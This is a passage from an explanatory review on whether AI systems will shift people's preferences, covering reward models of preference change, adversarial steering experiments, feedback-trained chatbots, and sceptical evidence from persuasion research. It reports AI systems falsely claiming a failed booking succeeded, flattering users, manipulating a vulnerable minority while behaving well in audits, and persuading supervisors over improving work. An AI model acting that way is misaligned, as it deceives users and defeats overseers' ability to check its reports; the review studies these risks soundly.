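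The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and applied it to recommender systems. A recommender trained to get clicks does better with users whose clicks it can predict, so it gains when users become more predictable. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) discuss the possibility that people with extreme views are easier to predict, which would reward a recommender for showing extremist content to people who do not yet hold such views. They add that it is unclear whether this happens.

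*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant has been trained with rewards for her later satisfaction. Encouraging her to eat well for years would earn it little reward, and soothing her worries about her health earns more, so it soothes her and orders the fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

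An AI system could have the same incentive toward the people who supervise it, since it might score better by persuading them to approve its work than by improving the work.

### Values outside their usual range

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that an AI system could damage people's values even while sincerely trying to help them. He compares human values to an image classifier, which can do well on ordinary photographs but fail on pictures unlike those it learned from. Someone can also deliberately make the classifier fail with an adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that no person would notice. Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of such problems. People formed their values in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range their judgements may be close to random.

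One of his examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it all right to switch the game off? Does it matter whether the owner saves it first, or saves it but never means to run it again, or knows that another computer is running an identical copy? People's instincts about killing and about switching off games didn't develop from cases like this one. Never switching anything off, to be safe, doesn't help much either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

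A helpful AI system could put people in many such situations. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or invent entertainment that some part of them cannot resist. It might also try to learn what people most want by offering them one thing after another and keeping whatever they like best. Dai points out that this amounts to a search for adversarial examples. Similarly, if someone asks for the most convincing moral argument for a view, the search may turn up one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

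The analogy with classifiers is weak in one respect, because classifiers fail on pictures very close to ones they handle well, whereas human reasoning has coped with conditions quite unlike those in which it evolved. People can also notice that a case is strange and stop to think. Dai accepts that gut feeling and explicit reasoning check each other, and that this often protects people from other people. He doubts that it would protect them from a system that searched much harder for ways to influence them, because both can go wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons his way to a conclusion he already liked. This is a guess, since nobody has yet tested such systems in this way. The prisoners in Korea and the visitors to the Unification Church's workshops mostly withstood a lot of human pressure, which counts a little against Dai's guess, but their captors and recruiters couldn't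 try a million variations.

Dai's other worry is deliberate manipulation. Once many people have capable AI systems, each can gain by using one to change other people's values, even if those people lose more than he gains. Training a system to manipulate people is fairly easy because success can be measured by whether the target accepts the new values or starts acting on them. A system that defends against manipulation has to distinguish it from useful information, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that. Ines could protect herself by cutting off all outside contact, but she would also stop learning.

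He thinks that agents with simple values have an advantage in this contest. In Ines's case, the bank wants to raise one number and has no doubt that it should. Ines wants security, some growth and a life in which she rarely thinks about funds, and she isn't sure how to weigh them. Her uncertainty is reasonable, but it makes her easier to persuade.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who has worked on the same problem, describes human values as underdefined, changeable and manipulable. The earlier experiments on preferences illustrate the last two. To show that values are also underdefined, he and Sören Mindermann proved that nobody can work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations. Ines, for example, keeps her money in the steady fund. She may dislike risk and be choosing well, or she may want a large gain and be choosing badly out of fear. An observer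 could even suppose that she wants to lose money and is choosing badly. Each explanation combines a goal with a way of pursuing it, and they all predict the same transfers, so the observer can't choose between them without a further assumption about how Ines makes mistakes.

A system that has to infer what Ines wants therefore has some leeway in what it concludes. If it can also influence what she says and does while it is learning, it can steer her towards whichever answer is easiest to satisfy. In a 2020 paper with colleagues at DeepMind, Armstrong called this rigging the learning process.

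### Patience and numbers

An incentive to change people matters little if a system has little effect on them. Burtell and Woodside give several reasons to expect a larger effect. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will work best. It doesn't tire, and it has no reputation to lose by being tedious. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see him only twice a year, but a chatbot can raise the subject as often as works best and adjust its wording based on what has persuaded other patients.

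Burtell and Woodside's main example is a virtual romantic partner. When a user says he is hungry, it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. After a televised debate, it asks what he thought and then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. Unlike a campaign advertisement, the conversation has to suit only him, and others like it can happen in millions of homes on the same evening. New opinions usually spread from person to person, which takes time and lets people argue about them. Burtell and Woodside fear that political institutions are unprepared for a change that reaches everybody directly. If most persuasion comes from machines, people's beliefs might depend on the few who run the machines, or on whatever makes a customer profitable.

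Some companies have already used the kind of reward that worries Russell. The designers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation. In the company's own study, its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text messages between people. These averages show that people kept talking, but not whether their wishes changed.

Burtell and Woodside also list reasons why AI systems might persuade less well than people. AI systems have no body language and have never tasted the food they recommend, and many people distrust new technology or the companies behind it. Burtell and Woodside were also unsure whether people would conform to a machine in private as they do to a group. Some of this is out of date, because many chatbots have learned to talk aloud since 2023, but a chatbot still can't go to a voter's door in Miami and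 talk about its own life.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues turn Russell's argument into a small mathematical model. The usual model of a decision problem has one fixed reward function that scores each action in each situation. In their model, the function depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times.

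In their simplest example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system either shows him some or does nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is a sceptic at the next step. The scores are:

| Action | Score from sceptical Bob | Score from converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

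Bob starts as a sceptic. Suppose he gives a score at each step, based on his preferences at that step, and training adds up the scores. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time work in roughly this way, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment. The behaviour that earns the highest total then depends on the system's horizon, which is the number of steps included in the total.

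Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20. Showing Bob conspiracy theories both times earns −100 + 100 = 0, because he is a sceptic and dislikes them the first time, but has been converted and enjoys them by the second. The system does better by leaving him alone. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by converting him. Over ten steps, the totals are 100 for doing nothing and 800 for converting him.

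Even if Bob hated his first exposure far more than this, converting him would still eventually produce a higher total. If that exposure scored −10,000, the total would be higher from the 113th step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for permanent changes. If the changed person yields a higher average score in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that maximises the running total will make the change, provided the horizon is long enough.

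If developers keep horizons short, they rule out influence that takes many steps and make other influence not worth the initial loss of reward. But a system that looks only one step ahead also misses later harms. Clickbait gets a click today but leads users to expect rubbish, and the system doesn't account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon can protect people from clickbait, but it can also expose them to what happened to Bob.

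### Which Bob counts?

Bob's case is hard because the two Bobs disagree about everything, including what should happen when the other is present. The sceptic wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer. The believer wants it always to show them, even if he lapses. Over three steps their verdicts look like this:

| Plan | Sceptical Bob judges every step | Converted Bob judges every step | Bob judges each step as he is then |
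|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | +30 | −300 | +30 |
| Always show | −300 | +300 | +100 |

One repair is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts as a sceptic, the system will then leave him alone, however far ahead it plans. But if it learns his preferences in a bad month, when he already believes in the conspiracies, it will show them to him every time. If he drifts back to scepticism and asks it to stop, his request will not affect the score, and converting him again will score highest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month may not release him, because while he believes in the conspiracies, he will say that he wants to carry on.

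Scoring an AI system by a person's initial preferences can even lead it to push the person away from those preferences. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it will not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still scored by his initial preferences.

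Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. The table gives the system's best course under each, assuming in Bob's case a horizon of at least three steps:

| Whose judgement counts | Sceptical Bob | Derek before he writes |
|---|---|---|
| The person as he is at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| The person as he is at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
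| The person as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| The person as he would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| The person at each step, with any influence on him ruled out | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| One version of the person, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
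| Every version, so that all must prefer the result to having no system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

If a system is judged by the person's views at the end, it would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because he would be a believer by the time he gave his verdict. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this, since people rate an answer after reading it.

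Two of the rules leave both men alone, but they also stop an AI personal trainer from nudging Diana to exercise. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and the trainer can nudge her or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, including when she is tired and would rather it didn't. Many people would say that the trainer may nudge Diana and that the recommender may not convert Bob. But the scores and steps are exactly the same in both cases, so no rule based only on those can treat them differently. A developer can get both results by deciding in advance that sceptical Bob and energetic Diana are the ones who count, but the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

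Someone might accept that, if the scores are right, Bob really is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the scores of different selves can be added on a common scale. If sceptical Bob knew how the sum worked, he could protect himself by scoring his first exposure at minus a million. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and so on without end. Anyone who accepts that Bob is better off converted needs a way to tell which Bob is exaggerating.

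### Steering real people's choices

Bob's scores are made up, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested something closer to Dai's analogy on real people. In each round of a simple game, a player chose one of two squares and saw a smiley face if the choice earned a reward and a sad face if it didn't. A hidden program decided beforehand which squares would earn a reward in each round. It was designed to get players to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the game, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often.

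The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary, until it could predict what a person would do next. They then had a second program play repeatedly against this simulated person, and rewarded it whenever the simulated person chose the target. They used a simulation because training on real people would have taken far too many games. Finally, they tested the second program on 157 people recruited online, while the first network tracked each player's choices and gave the program its estimate of the player's state.

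The players chose the target in 70% of rounds on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The program put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one, so hardly anyone saw them. The program found this method itself. It resembles leaving the bad year out of the fund's record, because every smiley face was genuine but the players saw a skewed selection of them. Similar programs succeeded in a task that required people to hold back a response and in a game about sharing money, where one version pushed people towards a fair split.

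This experiment meets part of the test that the earlier experiments on influence mostly failed, because the program pushed people towards a target fixed in advance. But the players had no reason to care which square they chose. They wanted smiley faces both before and after the game. The program changed their behaviour, and presumably their belief about which square would earn one. It also controlled everything the players learned about the squares, which no adviser does for Ines. The program was less effective on real players than on simulated ones, who chose the target in 76.4% of rounds.

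*Learning to Lie* (2025) reports a later experiment in which an AI assistant advised 25 teams of people. The assistant behaved well for ten rounds, then tried to harm the team's performance for fifteen, using a model of how people respond to it. The researchers tried two such models, and with both, teams scored lower than projected from the first ten rounds. Scores fell further with the model trained on data than with the one built from psychological theory. The size of the harm is uncertain because there were so few teams and the baseline was a projection. The harm was again to people's decisions, and the researchers caused it deliberately.

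### Training on thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users, and the training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the conversations. The researchers retrained the model on the ratings after each round of conversations. They never instructed it to manipulate anyone.

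They tried four kinds of conversation. In one, the model booked travel for the user, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever they seemed to think. The worst results came from the therapy conversations, where simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave high ratings to encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. All these behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

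Williams and colleagues point out that real patients often value a therapist who tells them hard truths, so they repeated the therapy conversations with two kinds of user. Most users gave sensible ratings, but the model still learned to manipulate the others, even when they made up only 2% of users, while behaving properly with everyone else. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because a company that checked a random sample of conversations would find nearly all of them fine. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

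However, the researchers had made the vulnerable users easy to recognise. They instructed the model that wrote the users' backgrounds to imply that these patients were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that the others were independent. Chatbots don't get such descriptions of real people, though people may reveal as much in a long conversation. And since the users were programs, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues admit that the ratings in the conversations about trying something harmful are unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users give such ratings.

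Two attempts to prevent the behaviour did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harm only a little but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another language model remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the model to learn subtler manipulation.

The experiment used a far weaker model than people use now, so it can't show what a current model would do. But a similar problem has since occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

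Williams and colleagues give good evidence for step 4 of the argument, that training can reward manipulation without anyone intending it, but less evidence that AI systems will change what people want. Their therapy model mostly found people who already had a harmful wish and encouraged them to act on it. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, too short for the model to give anyone a new wish and be rewarded for it later. Bob's recommender needed three steps even in a world where people change their minds immediately.

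### Would a real Bob convert?

That world is the weakest part of the model because a single exposure always converts Bob completely. No video turns every viewer into a conspiracy theorist, and the experiments on repetition and canvassing found average shifts of a fraction of a standard deviation.

Slower conversion does not by itself remove the incentive. Suppose each video has only a 1% chance of converting Bob, and he then stays converted as long as the videos continue. With the same scores, showing them every time still scores higher than doing nothing if the horizon is about 190 steps or longer, which a heavy user of short videos might reach in a few days. But a real user can also leave. A sceptic who keeps seeing content he hates will probably close the app long before the hundredth video, and the system then scores nothing from him. Since a converted user is worth ten times as much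 per step as a contented sceptic, showing the videos scores higher in the long run only if more than one sceptic in ten converts before leaving.

These thresholds follow from invented scores, so the exact figures mean nothing. But they show that a sceptic about this view has to establish that few people convert and many leave. In that case, a system that treats everyone alike will learn not to push them. The result with 2% of users weakens this defence, because a system that can tell people apart can push the few who are likely to convert and show everyone else cookery videos.

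Carroll and colleagues present their examples as proof that each rule can fail, and leave it to others to find out how often real systems fail in these ways. They concede that "doing nothing" is often hard to define. A recommender has to show Bob something, and whatever it shows may change him a little. They also assume that the system knows exactly how Bob's preferences change. No company knows this, but a system can learn what works without anyone writing it down, as the program in the game with two squares did.

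The horizon is easier to check because developers choose it. Companies already train recommenders to bring users back on later days, and chatbots to keep people talking. None of the experiments described here trained a system on real people over months and then measured whether what those people wanted had shifted in the direction that raised the system's reward. Such an experiment would be the best test of this view, but it would be hard to get an ethics committee to approve it.

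### Teachers change values too

Teachers, parents, therapists and friends all change what people want. A good music teacher takes a child who wants to stop practising and turns her into an adult who is glad she didn't. As with Bob, she objected at first but now approves. If changing someone's preferences were wrong in itself, education would be wrong too.

Carroll and colleagues accept this. They note that influence may be the whole point of a tutoring or therapy program, and they criticise several of their own rules for forbidding it. So a defender of this view has to say what separates the recommender from the teacher. Bob's new want disappears as soon as the videos stop, which makes it an adaptive preference by Jon Elster's test. That can't be the difference, because Diana's wish for nudges also disappears when her trainer stops, and few people would call the trainer a manipulator on that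 ground alone.

A better answer in Bob's case is that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues' model combines beliefs, moods and preferences in a single "state of mind" because, they say, current methods of learning what people want can't separate them. But we judge a change of belief by whether the new belief is true, and by that standard the recommender has harmed Bob, whatever he says afterwards. Alice's case is harder, at least if the assistant told her nothing false about her health and she simply came to care more about enjoying her food.

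In Alice's case, the plausible difference is why the influence happens. The music teacher would stop if she became convinced that the child was better off without the cello. The assistant would continue whether or not the change was good for Alice, because its training rewarded her satisfaction. This is close to Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference to reasons, and it has the same problem. Some teachers are paid by results, and a few care only about their reputation, yet their pupils may still come to want something worthwhile.

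A child also has many teachers who want different things for her, and she can compare them, while Alice has only one assistant, which is there at every meal. People help one another through changes of mind without any general theory of which self should count, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could reach similarly acceptable compromises. But people work out those compromises with others who can object, and Alice's assistant learned to make her stop objecting.

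## The view that people are hard to sway

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. In his view, real people are nearly the opposite of Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist after a single exposure. Political scientists who measure the effects of election campaigns have reached similar conclusions about voters. If they are right, AI systems will seldom manage to change people, even though training may well reward them for doing so.

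### What listeners check

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier starts from evolution, arguing that communication survives only if speakers and listeners both gain from it on average. If listening had done our ancestors more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. Chimpanzees come close to not listening. They generally take no notice when a person points to where something is, because they have little reason to trust one another. Humans accept far more from others, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check what they are told.

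The most basic check is plausibility. If someone tells Ines there is an elephant in her garden, she compares this with what she knows about elephants and gardens, and doubts it. An implausible claim can still convince her if a good argument supports it. People who are sure of the wrong answer to a logic puzzle usually give it up when someone shows them why it is wrong. In experiments, chatbots have talked some people out of conspiracy theories, which fits this part of the account.

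An implausible claim can also convince people if they trust the speaker. Their trust depends on how competent and honest they think he is. They judge competence by such things as whether he has seen what he is describing or has been right before, and honesty largely by what he stands to gain. Ines trusts her brother about most things, but not when she is playing poker against him and he advises her to fold.

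According to Mercier, when people misjudge what others tell them, they mostly trust too little. In one kind of experiment, people guess a quantity such as the length of the Nile and then hear another person's guess. If the other person is equally well informed, it would be sensible to move halfway toward their guess, but on average people move only a third of the way. Mercier also says that tired or distracted people are harder to persuade, because people who can't check a claim fall back on what they already believe.

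He interprets some famous demonstrations of obedience the same way. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, a scientist told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake, and about 60% supposedly continued to the highest voltage. But many participants suspected a trick, and among those who didn't, only about a quarter went that far. Participants also tended to refuse when simply ordered to continue, so the scientist had to argue that the experiment mattered. In his view, the participants rightly trusted a prestigious university not to let them kill anybody.

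### Why propaganda mostly fails

A television advertisement does badly on nearly all of these checks. Viewers don't know how competent the advertiser is, they suspect its motives, and thirty seconds is too short for a serious argument. They are left to judge the message by its plausibility, so it appeals mainly to people who already half agree with it. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier concludes that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail to persuade large groups.

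Mercier argues that the false beliefs held by millions of people don't show that people are easy to sway, because they mostly wanted to believe these things or would have come to believe them anyway. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of Galen, the ancient physician historians often blame for centuries of it. Some people in every society distrust vaccines, though the reasons they give vary from place to place. Mercier estimates that fake news makes up at most 2% or 3% of what circulates on social networks, and the people who read it are overwhelmingly those whose politics it already suits.

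Mercier adds that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them. Someone who believes that the CIA planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 will say so openly at a conference, though he should be afraid to if he really thinks the agency murders people who get in its way. By contrast, an employee who sees her boss shredding documents is frightened and keeps quiet. Mercier calls the employee's belief intuitive and the conspiracy theorist's reflective. If Mercier is right, changing what people tell a survey may not change much of what they do.

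Part of Mercier's argument is hard to disprove, because whenever a bad idea spreads, he can say that people already wanted it. He does admit that he can't explain why homeopathy is so popular in France. Experiments can test whether a message itself changes minds by randomising who receives it, so that people who already wanted the idea are about equally common among those who get the message and those who don't.

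### Forty-nine studies of campaigns

The best evidence of this kind comes from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine new studies. Kalla and Broockman also tested the doorstep conversations in Miami about transgender people.

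They worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to voters' homes. Most of the new studies followed the Miami design, with random assignment, a placebo conversation and a series of online surveys. In the persuasive conversation, canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and described the candidates' records on it. Later surveys asked how the voters would vote. (Two of the nine studies had no random assignment and compared changes in opinion over time.)

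In the existing experiments, campaign contact during the last two months before a general election changed about one vote in 800. Kalla and Broockman thought the evidence allowed for one in 175 at most. When they combined their own studies with earlier ones on canvassing and phone calls, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 1.7. Their best estimate is therefore that such contact has no effect on whom people vote for.

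The common assumption that opposing campaigns cancel out each other's effects can't explain this result, because a rival campaign didn't know which voters were in which group and couldn't have answered the message in only one of them. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the autumn voters have heard everything they care to remember, and they infer the rest from the party label.

Persuasion works better in contests without party labels. In votes on ballot measures, such as a new tax, contact changed the result by 3.2 points on average. In a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points a week after the visits. Early contact can also work in a general election, but the effect fades. In August 2016, the canvassers won support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate, but that gain had disappeared by election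 day.

The finding is therefore narrower than the claim that nobody can be persuaded. Ines is more like a primary voter than a general-election voter, because neither fund has a party label and she has heard little about either. Kalla and Broockman didn't study what happens when a candidate changes position or the news changes. Their experiments also mostly tested a single contact, so many contacts might have a larger effect.

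Kalla and Broockman's main exception is Working America, which used early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable, then concentrated on them. They estimate that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. They warn that such exceptions may be flukes, and say that only campaigns with a lot of money and skill can search for persuadable voters like this. The exception is still worrying, because a company whose chatbot holds millions of conversations a week could run the same kind of search much more cheaply.

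### Reach, attention and rivals

The sceptics' other main argument is about exposure. It starts from a simple sum:

*Total effect = people reached × share who engage × shift per person − what rival messages undo*

A persuasion experiment measures the shift per person. Researchers recruit the participants, pay them for their attention and usually keep rivals out of the conversation. Outside the experiment, all the other terms matter too. The table compares a very persuasive campaign chatbot with a weak television advertisement in a country of 10 million voters. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

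| | Persuasive chatbot | Weak advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 1% | 50% |
| People who engage | 20,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Votes changed per 1,000 who engage | 50 | 2 |
| Votes changed before rivals respond | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Votes that rivals win back | 400 | 3,200 |
| Total effect | 600 votes | 4,800 votes |

The chatbot is 25 times as persuasive per person, but the advertisement changes eight times as many votes. If all 2 million people had engaged with the chatbot, as they would in a paid study, and no rival had answered, it would have changed 100,000 votes instead of 600.

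This argument depends mostly on the low rate of engagement, the number researchers know least about. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, helped run one of the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. It says that the strongest effects came from long conversations full of information, and that it is uncertain to what extent people would have them outside a study.

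Rivals can win people back after a chatbot has persuaded them, as in the table, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that AI-generated messages for both sides will cancel out. Rivals can also reach voters before the chatbot does. Voters who have already heard both sides are harder to move, which reduces the shift per person.

Mercier applies the exposure argument to AI, though he says he knows little about language models. He argues that a campaign can already hire someone to write an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars. Getting people to read it is harder, and a thousand more articles would not give anyone more time to read. He accepts that conversation is more persuasive than print, because the speaker can answer each listener's objections, but he doubts that anyone can do it on a large scale. Chatbots partly overcome this problem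 because they can talk with many people at once, but each listener's time is still limited.

### Simon's case

Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies the social effects of AI, gives the most recent version of this argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon 2026). He accepts that chatbots can persuade. He cites a large British experiment in which they moved attitudes by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and a preprint in which they beat experienced campaigners at getting people to give money. The second result makes it harder to dismiss the effects as mere survey answers, which Mercier's distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs might otherwise justify.

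But Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is even harder. He compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about it while still preferring white wine. That could matter in a close election, but it leaves most people on the side they started on.

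He also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that changing one vote costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. The AI conversation itself costs almost nothing, so most of the AI figure is presumably the cost of getting people's attention. For the same money, a campaign that switched to AI would persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many people, a gain that is useful but not revolutionary. The comparison is also shaky, because if Kalla and Broockman are right about general elections, a traditional campaign may spend its $100 near election day and persuade nobody.

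Simon's essay is about persuasion, which he distinguishes from manipulation, so it is only indirect evidence about assistants like the one in Ines's bank. The exposure argument also applies to deception, because deception still needs an audience. But deception may shift each person more, and people who don't notice it have no reason to look for a rival view.

### Fluent machines

The checks Mercier describes evolved among people who mostly knew one another. A machine may pass them for the wrong reasons, and Mercier (2017) himself raises the possibility that an "adaptive lag" would leave people gullible when they face new challenges.

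The check on competence looks especially vulnerable. People who can answer immediately and in detail usually know the subject, so fluency is a reasonable sign of competence in a human speaker. A language model, however, is just as fluent when it is wrong. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that the most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, and that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Participants seem to have responded to evidence, as Mercier would expect, but they had little chance to check whether it was true.

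A sceptic can reply that people look things up when it matters, and that a source which is often wrong loses its reputation. Mercier thinks people have always relied mainly on reputation to decide what to trust. People have long been able to fake photographs, he points out, yet readers still trust a picture in the *New York Times* because the newspaper stands behind it. Reputation is a good guide when mistakes come to light quickly, but Ines may not learn for five years that the advice was bad, and even then she could blame the market.

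To check whether a speaker is honest, she needs to know what the speaker wants. A poker opponent's motive is obvious, but an assistant's may be written in instructions that nobody outside the bank has read. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, most people who talked to an agent with a hidden objective called it helpful. The bank's reputation makes this worse, because the bank both vouches for the assistant and gains from the sale.

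The evolutionary argument is also weaker than it looks, because it shows only that listening must benefit people on average. Someone can be fooled every week and still gain overall from listening to others. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts Mercier's claim that people are discriminating, but doubts that this makes successful deception rare. The two claims are easy to confuse, but there is much better evidence that people are discriminating than that successful deception is rare.

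If machines often fool people, Mercier expects people to stop listening before they start believing everything. That would limit manipulation, but people would also reject a lot of good information. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon considers a steady loss of trust in institutions a greater danger than AI swaying elections.

### Wants have fewer guards

The checks Mercier describes are all ways of judging whether a claim is true, or whether the speaker is likely to know and tell the truth. They offer little protection against influence that doesn't depend on claims. A gambling machine, for example, can keep someone playing without convincing them of anything. When his interviewer suggested that these machines exploit a weakness in the human mind, Mercier agreed that something like that was happening, but said it worked on mechanisms outside his account.

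This is important for the view that AI systems will be driven to change what people want. Alice's assistant may have told her nothing false. A recommender can keep people watching, and a companion chatbot can make them look forward to its next message, without getting past their judgement of evidence. Even if Mercier is entirely right about belief, people could still be open to having their wants changed in these ways.

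As a partial defence, he notes that most people who gamble or drink do so in moderation and enjoy it, and only a minority get into serious trouble. Wants therefore have some stability of their own, whatever the mechanism. But a system that can identify that minority, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with simulated users, doesn't need to tempt anyone else.

### When people start the conversation

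The exposure argument is strongest against a stranger who wants attention and much weaker against an assistant that people already consult, because they supply the attention themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate has the better housing plan has chosen the subject and wants an answer, and no one else is competing to give it. Restructured News' *Believe Me* therefore treats chatbots debating people into submission as a smaller concern than whether the systems people use for information will be honest brokers.

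Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 million of the 10 million voters use the same assistant and 20% of them, or 1 million people, ask it about the election. If a slight slant in its answers changes only 10 votes per 1,000 people, a fifth of the campaign chatbot's rate, it changes 10,000 votes. If rivals win back 40% of those, as before, 6,000 remain, ten times the campaign chatbot's total.

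A sceptic can dispute the figure of 10 in 1,000. Kalla and Broockman found that voters could barely be swayed near an election, and people who ask an AI a question still have their party loyalties. A company that slanted its answers would also risk exposure by journalists and competitors. But each user sees only her own conversation, so a slight slant is harder to spot than a false headline that everyone can read. The argument also applies to many choices besides voting, such as which fund to buy, where people usually have fewer loyalties.

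Mercier also concedes that people sometimes fail to notice when several opinions come from one source, a weakness that AI assistants make more serious. If Ines's brother, a colleague and a neighbour all recommend the risky fund, she will reasonably take that as three pieces of evidence, even if they all asked the same assistant. Mercier notes that in experiments a few stubborn people usually break such chains of agreement. But they can do so only if they have formed their own opinion from another source.

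### What would count against the view

In the most direct test, researchers would study people who already use an assistant, without paying them to talk to it, and randomly give some of them a version that favours one side. They would leave all the participants' other sources of information in place and measure beliefs and choices weeks after the slant ended. If the slanted version changed many more than one vote in 175 near a general election, and the change lasted, the expectation from campaigns that people are hard to sway would no longer apply to AI. An eight-week field experiment has begun to study such questions outside the laboratory, and the US midterm elections in November 2026 will be another opportunity to do so.

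Mercier's account needs a different test. It holds that people change their minds when they hear good arguments, so a large effect alone would not refute it. Evidence would count against it if people were persuaded just as much after learning that the assistant earned a commission, or if bad arguments worked as well as good ones on people who had the time and knowledge to tell them apart. Neither test would show much about changes in what people want, which researchers would have to track over months.

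## The view that everyday use changes people without anyone intending it

Ines has quarrelled with her brother. She never paid him back for a holiday, he brought it up in front of their parents, and she walked out. That night she describes the quarrel to the chatbot she uses for recipes and spreadsheets. It has no hidden instructions, and nobody profits from the quarrel. The chatbot tells her that her feelings make sense and that her brother shouldn't have embarrassed her. She feels better and decides not to ring him.

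People who worry about everyday use think that conversations like this one will change people more than any sales talk from Ines's bank. The sceptics' point about attention has little force here, because Ines started the conversation. The checks that Mercier describes don't help her much either, since she already finds it plausible that she was in the right, and the chatbot has no obvious motive to mislead her. She will also ask it another question tomorrow. If each conversation has a small effect and the effects last, they could add up to more than a campaign achieves. The case is weakest on whether the effects last, because most of the experiments measured people immediately.

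### How approval teaches agreement

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. An ordinary training method can produce it. A company asks people to compare pairs of answers from its language model, then trains a second program, called a preference model, to predict which answer people will like. It then trains the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

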